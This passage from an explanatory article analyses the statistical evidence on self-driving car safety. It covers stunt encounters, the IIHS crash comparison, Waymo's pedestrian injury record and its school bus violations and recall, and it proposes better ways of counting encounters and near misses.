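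Six encounters have a reasonably clear record of a car avoiding a collision. They are the duck chase, the leapfroggers, the three times the man jumped or feinted at the Cybercab, and the two influencers who lined up in front of a Waymo like football players. Suppose a car fails in a fraction p of such encounters, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n of them without failing is:

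(1 − p)ⁿ

At 95 percent confidence, a clean record rules out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. The highest rate that six encounters leave open is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39 percent

A car that failed almost two times in five would still have a 5 percent chance of producing this record. The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the sample grows.

| Encounters, all without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them |
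|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If there are no failures in n encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by n when n is large. After a single failure, it would take about 4,700 encounters, rather than about 3,000, to bring the bound down to 0.1 percent.

The 39 percent figure is an upper limit. The true rate is probably far lower, because self-driving cars brake for pedestrians all day and rarely hit one. That is a reason to trust ordinary driving data, to which the six encounters add very little.

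Even the bound is too generous, because it combines three different driving systems. Google's cars account for two of the encounters, and two successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 78 percent. The Cybercab's three encounters all involved the same man on the same street.

Collecting 3,000 encounters with a single system would fix that problem, but the calculation would still assume that future encounters will resemble past ones, and people adapt. Suppose a car has a weakness that 1 stunt in 10,000 triggers by chance. There is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 stunts would all miss it. If someone then posted the trick online and one performer in ten copied it, the failure rate would rise from 0.01 percent to about 10 percent without any change to the car.

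The software also changes, so a clean record applies only to the versions that produced it. An update that improves one kind of driving can make another worse. Waymo, for example, says its trouble with school buses began with an update. Engineers can check for such problems by rerunning recorded encounters in simulation, but this misses encounters they never recorded.

### Fifty million miles without a driver

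Statistics from ordinary driving avoid the selection problem because companies must report their crashes whether or not the car did well. Teoh and colleagues made one of the most careful independent comparisons for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. Their study, which also supplied the figures on rear-end crashes, appeared in July 2026 and covers four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

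The main difficulty was that the two sets of crash data had different reporting thresholds. NHTSA required companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report a dented bumper. So the researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the car, asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?"

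The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies, and removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, events that weren't really crashes, and two incidents with incomplete descriptions. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 crashes were, or might be, serious enough to report. In 64 of these, a Waymo car was driving with no one at the wheel.

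| Area | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 percent lower. The human figures cover about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the Waymo figures. Adjusting for the different mix of cities barely changes the result. At the local human rate in each area, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

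Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging which crashes a person would report is subjective, but they included doubtful crashes in Waymo's count. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were only "maybe" serious enough to report. Without those, Waymo's rate would be about 88 percent lower than the human rate. To check their judgments, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports from all companies and found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 percent of those they had judged too minor.

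Other limits are harder to assess. The San Francisco comparison uses human driving across a wide region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If the city's streets are harder to drive, this could make Waymo look worse than it was. The injury comparison makes Waymo look better because 31 of the 64 cars had no passengers who could be hurt. The study also can't show how other companies' cars perform, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. The researchers also point out that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe".

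The study includes too few pedestrian crashes to show whether Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, let alone how they handle the rare pedestrian who jumps out on purpose. In fifty million miles, Waymo had one reportable crash in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. That is 76 percent fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 97 percent fewer to 69 percent more.

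### Seven injured pedestrians

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance. Through June 2026, its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93 percent fewer than the 93 Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, seven crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 84 to 97 percent. The result has been stable so far. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) found a 92 percent reduction over the first 56.7 million miles.

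The estimate of 93 is the less certain part. Waymo starts from police records, then adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 63 and the reduction 89 percent.

At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have hit only about 23 pedestrians over the same distance, and Waymo's seven would be 69 percent fewer. That human total is much lower than Waymo's estimate, probably largely because Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban regions, including suburbs where few people walk. Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable, and its estimate is probably closer to the truth. But even compared with 23, seven is too few to be plausibly due to chance, so Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer pedestrians per mile than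 human drivers do.

Cars that injure so few pedestrians must be good at detecting people and braking for them, which also helps protect people performing stunts. But stunts are such a small part of the total that the average is a poor measure of how safely the cars handle them. If people had staged one every million miles, there would have been about 271 over Waymo's whole record. If the cars had injured one performer in every 100, stunts would account for about three of the seven injuries. Without those injuries, the total would have been four and the reduction 96 percent instead of 93. A 1 percent chance of injuring someone in each stunt would be alarming, but it would have little effect on the published result.

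### The school buses

Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that all 50 US states require drivers going either way on an undivided two-lane road to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading. The driver's handbook therefore has a clear rule for school buses, whereas it has none for a duck chase, as Urmson remarked. The bus also has flashing red lights and a stop-sign arm. The correct response is to stop and wait, which self-driving cars are supposed to be best at.

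Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses but drove on too early. The company explained why in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

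The car detected the bus and yielded to it, then misinterpreted why the bus was stopped, so the failure was in understanding rather than braking. A record of correct stops from before the update would not have ruled out this error, because the fault came from combining a new prediction method with an old, sensible rule.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. The company installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the update had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

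The violations continued, and by 1 December Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, as The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports. The rate fell only slightly, from 20 violations in about 15 weeks to four in roughly four weeks of school, and the counts are too small to establish a real improvement.

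The district also helped Waymo stage a test. In early December it lent the company seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three more violations followed. Waymo said the session collected data on light patterns and conditions, so the company may have meant it to inform a later update rather than to confirm that the earlier one worked.

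On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency found that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the recall fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding of fault and that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

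"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards was much longer. Most of the incidents could have come after the correction even if it had halved the rate. For example, two incidents a week for nine weeks make 18, while one a week for 20 weeks makes 20. But at half the rate, some cars would still have driven past children.

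Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the district's cameras and police have kept working as before, this is good evidence of progress. At one citation a week, Waymo would have expected about 20 in the school weeks since then, with a negligible chance of receiving none. However, the improvement seems to have come months after the update Waymo first presented as the solution.

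### Learning from one case

The repeated violations suggest that Waymo corrected only one of several causes. The violation on 12 January came from a remote agent's wrong answer, not from how the software treats priority vehicles. Austin's transportation director complained that some cars hadn't stopped at all, which doesn't match a fault that made waiting cars leave early. Atlanta's count of violations goes back to May 2025, according to Blad, months before the release that Waymo blamed.

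The same could be true of a stunt. If a robotaxi hit someone who jumped out from behind a pole, engineers could adjust the software to handle that jump. But to know whether they had fixed the underlying weakness, they would also need to vary the pole, the timing and the person, and then watch what happened on the street.

Failures are still far more informative than successes. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it had seen a report of one Waymo going around a school bus in Atlanta. The cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned, correctly, that other similar incidents were likely. If only one such incident in 20 reaches the news, a single report suggests about 20 incidents, and cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. A single success is much weaker evidence of reliability, since even an unreliable car succeeds most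 of the time.

The Austin police's comparison with human drivers is less convincing. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford told FOX 7 that about 98 percent of people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second, implying that people learn from one fine and Waymo had not. But most drivers would be unlikely to get caught twice even if they learned nothing. If half a million people drive in Austin, the district's roughly 7,000 violations involved at most 1.4 percent of them. Waymo's total also covers a whole fleet, so it isn't comparable with one person's record. The better criticism is that Waymo can correct every car within two weeks, which no city can do with its drivers, yet the violations continued after it had done so.

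### Counting encounters and near misses

In a January statement quoted by Blad, Waymo defended its school bus record by saying that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". A count of encounters is useful because it can be used to calculate a failure rate. If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week and passed one illegally, they would be failing in 0.05 percent of encounters. But Waymo did not define an encounter, so its count may include driving past moving buses, which doesn't test whether a car will stop. A meaningful rate requires the number of times a car met a bus with its red lights on and the number of times it failed to stay stopped.

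A fair comparison would need the same figure for human drivers. Drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, but that estimate doesn't include how often drivers stop. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could count how many human drivers and Waymos stopped and how many didn't, using the same equipment and definition for both.

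For stunts, companies would have to count every time a person unexpectedly entered the space a car needed to stop in. They could record the smallest distance between the person and the car, the hardest braking, whether the car moved while someone was close to it, and whether remote staff stepped in. The results should be reported separately for each software release, so that good results from an old version don't hide problems in a new one. To avoid the selection bias in videos, an outside reviewer could draw 100 encounters at random and publish every outcome. If none went wrong, that would put an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate, which is much tighter than any bound from six videos.

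Near misses would help because there are more of them. A count of seven injuries has a statistical uncertainty of about 38 percent. If there were 20 near misses for every injury, the count would be 140 and the uncertainty about 8 percent, so researchers could detect a dangerous change in the software much sooner. A near miss needs a measurable definition, such as the 1.5-second gap that Wang and colleagues used in their simulations. Otherwise a company could improve its record by changing what it counts. Researchers would also have to check that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries.

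American rules don't require companies to report any of this. NHTSA collects crash reports, and in June 2025 it stopped requiring them for many minor crashes. That makes comparisons with human drivers easier but removes some of the crashes most similar to near misses. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their monthly mileage for each location, and NHTSA to record who or what was driving just before impact. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't "good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These changes would improve estimates of the crash rate, but there would still be no public record of a stunt that ends without a crash.

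Counts of ordinary encounters can't show how a car performs when someone searches for a weakness. To test that, a regulator could pay outside testers to try to make a car fail on a closed road, using dummies, and publish the numbers of attempts and failures. Data on ordinary encounters would accumulate quickly. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles met one stunt a month, the fleet would pass 3,000 encounters in about 20 days, possibly before the next release replaced the software.
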